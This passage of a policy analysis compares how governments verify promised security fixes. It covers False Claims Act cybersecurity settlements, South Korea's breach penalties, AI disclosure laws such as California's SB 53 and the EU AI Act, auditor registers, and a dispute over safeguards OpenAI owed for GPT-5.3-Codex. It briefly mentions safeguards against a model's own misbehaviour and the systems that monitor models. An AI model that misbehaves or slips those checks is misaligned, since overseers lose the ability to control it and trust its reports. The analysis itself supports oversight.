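| Announced | 1 September | 3 November | 13 November |
| Payment | $2.04 million | $13 million | $5 million |
| Period of the allegations | April 2020 to December 2023 | January 2018 to October 2024 | January 2018 to August 2025 |
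| Main allegation | One network did not meet the defence department's security requirements. | Required protections, security plans, repair plans and self-assessments were missing. | Security and repair plans were inadequate, and the company did not control access to protected information. |
| Who sued first | A former employee | The former security director | Two whistleblowers, separately |

The settlements did not decide whether any of the companies broke the law. Honeywell and ILC did not admit liability, and companies may settle even when the case against them is weak, to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Arnold & Porter notes that very few companies have fought such cases, so courts have had few chances to test the allegations.

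The ILC case bears most directly on promised fixes. Outside consultants allegedly told the company in November 2018, and again in September 2024, that dozens of required protections were missing. For much of that period, ILC allegedly had no plan to add them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026). The missing protections would have produced scores of −59 and 21 on the department's scale, which runs up to 110, but ILC did not report those scores.

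As in the MORSE case, the company had paid for outside findings that its customer did not see. ILC's former security director said he first raised his concerns inside the company, without result. He will receive $2.35 million, about 18% of the settlement. ILC will also pay him $180,000, apparently to settle his claim that it dismissed him for speaking up.

He also sued a security firm that had worked for ILC and was accredited to certify defence contractors. The government did not join that part of the case, and the parties dropped it, so it isn't evidence that the firm did anything wrong. But the risk of such a suit gives certifiers a reason to worry about more than pleasing their clients.

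Johnson Controls supplied heating, cooling and other building services under 25 contracts or subcontracts. The government alleged that the company lacked "sufficient information regarding its systems". If so, it could not have known whether any fix covered everything it should. The whistleblower in Honeywell's case alleged that a firewall was "a smokescreen to hide its inadequate security practices", according to National Law Review's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Signals Continued Commitment to Enforcement Priorities* (2026).

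Some of the allegations are more about paperwork than security. *Paper Trail Liability* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, counts at least six settlements since October 2024 in which a missing or deficient security plan or repair plan was a central allegation. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) notes that a contractor may be in breach for lacking a repair plan even if it has already made the repair. A settlement is therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable a company's systems were.

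The ILC settlement is also weak evidence that anyone has since fixed the missing protections. According to Steptoe, it doesn't require a monitor, repairs or further reports. The defence department can send its own assessors, but the settlement doesn't oblige it to. A better settlement would require an independent assessor to retest the missing protections and report the result to the government.

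### Whether the payments deter

In the year to September 2025, the Justice Department recovered more than $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements, according to Mondaq (2026), and the yearly amount had more than tripled in each of the past two years. The $52 million was less than 1% of the record $6.8 billion that the department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports for all kinds of false claims, most of them in health care.

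In one of that year's cases, Georgia Tech's research arm paid $875,000 after the government alleged that its self-assessed score of 98 was for a "fictitious" environment, according to National Law Review (2026). The score did not correspond to any system the organisation used for its contracts.

Companies that settle usually pay about twice the government's loss, not three times. Half of ILC's payment was restitution. Honeywell's restitution was $972,628, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Settlement Agreement* (2026), and its total payment was 2.1 times that amount.

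Suppose the government's loss equals what the company gained by misreporting. Paying it back cancels the gain, and only the rest of the settlement is a penalty. The deterrence condition from the inspection model then becomes very simple:

*chance of being caught ≥ 1 / multiple paid*

A false report stops being profitable only if the company has at least a 50% chance of being caught under double damages, or 33% under triple damages. The real chance is unknown, but there were only 17 settlements in about five years in an industry with tens of thousands of contractors. Unless serious misreporting is very rare, most contractors who do it probably aren't caught. Legal fees, lost contracts and damaged careers also deter false reports, and may well matter more than the payment.

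The same arithmetic applies to a company that discovers its own false report. The defence contractor Aero Turbine and its owner disclosed their violations voluntarily and paid about 1.5 times the government's loss, according to National Law Review. At that rate, a company that would pay twice the loss if caught can expect to save money by confessing only if its chance of being caught is above 75%. A larger discount for confessing, or triple damages for those caught after staying silent, would give more companies a reason to confess.

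### South Korea's daily charges

The False Claims Act depends on a government payment, but South Korea has chosen penalties that apply to private companies whether or not they sell to the state. Its parliament amended the law on information networks on 12 March 2026, after a year of serious breaches, and the Cabinet approved the amendment on 24 March. The amendment takes effect six months after official publication.

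The government can now impose a daily charge on a company that withholds material from a breach investigation, submits false material, obstructs an inspection or ignores an order to correct a problem. The charge can reach 0.03% of the company's average daily revenue, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026). The amendment also creates a charge for companies that don't faithfully carry out measures the government recommends to prevent another breach, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). A company can therefore be liable for failing to make a fix, separately from any liability for the breach itself.

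The daily charge is small. A company with yearly revenue of 10 trillion won would pay at most about 8 million won a day, or 3 billion won (0.03% of its revenue) for a whole year of noncompliance. If deliberate or grossly negligent conduct leads to two or more breaches within five years, the company can face a penalty of up to 3% of revenue, or 300 billion won in this example. Preventing a second breach is therefore worth far more to the company than avoiding the daily charge.

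Telecoms companies had been suspected of discarding servers to hide that they had been hacked, and critics complained that the old law made hiding a breach the better choice. The amendment raises the maximum prison sentence for failing to preserve evidence from two years to five. The government can also inspect a company when there are signs of a breach, without waiting for the company to report it.

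### What AI developers must report

Laws written for frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, mostly require developers to describe their safeguards and report serious incidents. These laws differ greatly in who can check a developer's statements and how they penalize false ones.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reports | A published safety framework, reports on new models, and reports of critical incidents | Published safety protocols, and incident reports within 72 hours | Risk assessments, technical documents and reports of serious incidents for the most capable general-purpose models |
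| Who can check | The state attorney general can sue, but there is no routine verification. | A new office in the state's financial regulator, with lawsuits by the attorney general | The European AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. |
| Cost of a false statement | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
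| Protection for insiders | Employees who report safety violations | The state's general law against retaliation | The EU's general whistleblower rules |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It makes a large developer's own safety framework binding, so a developer that promises a safeguard and then leaves it out may be breaking the law. This means legislators don't have to design safeguards for models that don't exist yet. But it also gives developers a reason to promise little, or to use vague wording like "may consider", which most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined already contained.

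Before passing the law, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). The exemption should protect an engineer who relied on a sound test whose result later proved wrong, but not an executive who reported a fix without asking whether anyone had tested it, which would be hard to call reasonable.

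The smallest developer that the law treats as large has $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine would be 0.2% of its revenue. If delaying a release to finish a safeguard would cost $10 million, the fine would not deter a false report even if the developer were certain to be caught, because the developer would still be $9 million better off. The European maximum is far higher for the biggest companies, and could reach €600 million for one with €20 billion in revenue.

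Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance with the law and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The organisation was arguing against making the law a national standard, but its description is accurate. A developer must send California summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally, but these are confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with what employees or evaluators have seen.

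The law preserves some evidence. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer that redacts part of a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and must keep the full version for five years. If someone later questions a completed fix, investigators can find out what the developer knew when it published the document. At Davis-Besse, the government was able to prove that statements were false because it had records of that kind.

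SB 53 gives insiders less support than the False Claims Act does. Legislators removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, although contractors may test models or run the systems that monitor them. The law also offers whistleblowers no share of the penalty. Even 30% of $1 million would be a modest reward for someone who might lose a well-paid job and struggle to find another in a small industry. It is unclear how far any such law would have helped the researchers OpenAI dismissed, because the two sides dispute the relevant facts.

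The EU's Code of Practice lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their riskiest models. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a suitable one. The AI Office can compare these reports with its own tests, while no California agency is required to make such a comparison. But the power to evaluate models is useful only if the office has enough skilled staff, and Founders Pledge doubts that it does.

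### Laws about the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on outside checks of AI systems. SB 813 establishes how outside verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to the news site CIO Dive. SB 813's sponsor describes it as the first state framework of its kind in the country (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (2026)).

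According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a state agency designate auditors with demonstrated expertise. These auditors could check whether an AI system complied with state law, or assess it against a more demanding safety standard. Assessment against the more demanding standard could be more informative, because a developer can comply with SB 53 by following a weak framework of its own.

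A register helps customers and regulators avoid unqualified auditors, but it gives developers no reason to hire a strict one. Gujarat's pollution auditors also needed official certification, but most of their passing results for airborne particles were false. California would get more from the new system if the state sometimes chose the auditor and paid a second auditor to repeat part of the work.

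The Illinois audit law, SB 315, fills the gap in verification that SB 53 leaves. The audit requirement begins in 2028, so legislators have more than a year to decide how to keep developers from picking lenient auditors.

### A dispute over a promised safeguard

Even with a binding framework, people can disagree about what a developer promised. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and as a precaution treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required additional safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not applying them.

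OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

The disagreement was about whether the framework required the safeguards, so testing the model's defences could not resolve it. An evaluator could examine OpenAI's evidence about how long the model could work alone, but that evidence would be irrelevant if the framework required the safeguards for every model rated High. Someone with authority would first have to decide what the framework meant.

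OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since a company may well draft a rule less precisely than it intended. But a framework does little to constrain a developer that can settle ambiguities in its own favour after building a model. To avoid this, developers could have an outside assessor apply each framework to several hypothetical models before the framework takes effect. If the assessor and the company disagree about which safeguards a model needs, the company should rewrite the rule before it has a product to release.

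### Voluntary accords and proposed licences

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It may still lead companies to appoint auditors sooner than the law requires, but it sets no penalty for choosing a lenient auditor or ignoring a critical one.

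The FRONTIER Act, a proposal for licensed verification bodies, would give outside checks a firmer basis if the final law also funds a regulator to repeat some of the verifiers' tests.

### Inspectors, private verifiers or industry bodies

Mitch and colleagues, in a study for RAND, identify leadership, requirements, verification and enforcement as the four parts of a working regime. We can use these to compare the arrangements for AI. SB 53 has requirements and some enforcement but little verification. The White House accord provides for verification but has no enforcement. US defence contracting has detailed requirements and a strong law against false claims, but the department suspended most of its outside verification in July.

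RAND's case studies suggest that a new audit requirement will achieve little if nobody has the capacity to act on the results. India's auditors found that problem in Gujarat, where the regulator did not question audits with missing calculations. RAND's studies don't establish that a model from one industry will work in another.

State inspectors have the clearest authority. They can demand access, don't depend on the developer for work, and can order a developer to stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission works this way at power plants. Frontier AI has few developers, so a government would not need thousands of inspectors, as it would for defence suppliers. But it would need people who understand the newest models, and AI companies can pay them much more than the government can. Inspectors may also face pressure from a government that wants its own companies to stay ahead.

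Licensed private verifiers can pay higher salaries and bring in different specialists for biology, hacking and model behaviour. They can also disagree with one another, which makes it easier to spot a weak assessment. But each customer has great power in a market with perhaps five or six big ones. An honest auditor in Gujarat might lose one client in 15, while a verifier of frontier AI that upset one developer might lose a fifth of its business. If verifiers are licensed, a regulator therefore also needs to assign them to developers.

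In supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes the rules and checks its members while a government agency supervises it. The North American power grid uses this model, with NERC and its regional bodies answering to FERC. Industry engineers know the equipment and can update technical rules faster than a legislature can. FERC can also run its own audits, so utilities can't rely entirely on a lenient industry body. The Frontier Model Forum already writes guidance on safeguards and outside assessments, but its members are AI developers and no agency supervises it as FERC supervises NERC. If it could declare safety problems closed now, developers would be collectively assessing their own fixes.

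These models can be combined. A government agency could have the right to enter any developer's systems and choose which reported fixes to check, and it could assign licensed verifiers to do most of the testing. An industry body could maintain shared tests and suggest new ones, but would not decide whether its members had passed. This would need fewer government specialists than direct inspection, and developers would not choose which fixes were checked or who checked them.

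Even before such an agency exists, a government that buys AI could write specific safeguards into its contracts, require a retest after each reported fix, and make payment depend on the result. In the United States, a developer that knowingly billed the government based on a false report could owe triple damages, and an employee or contractor who exposed it could claim a share of the money recovered. The contracts could not have dealt with OpenAI's July training and testing failures unless they also required safeguards for models that a company uses only for its own research.
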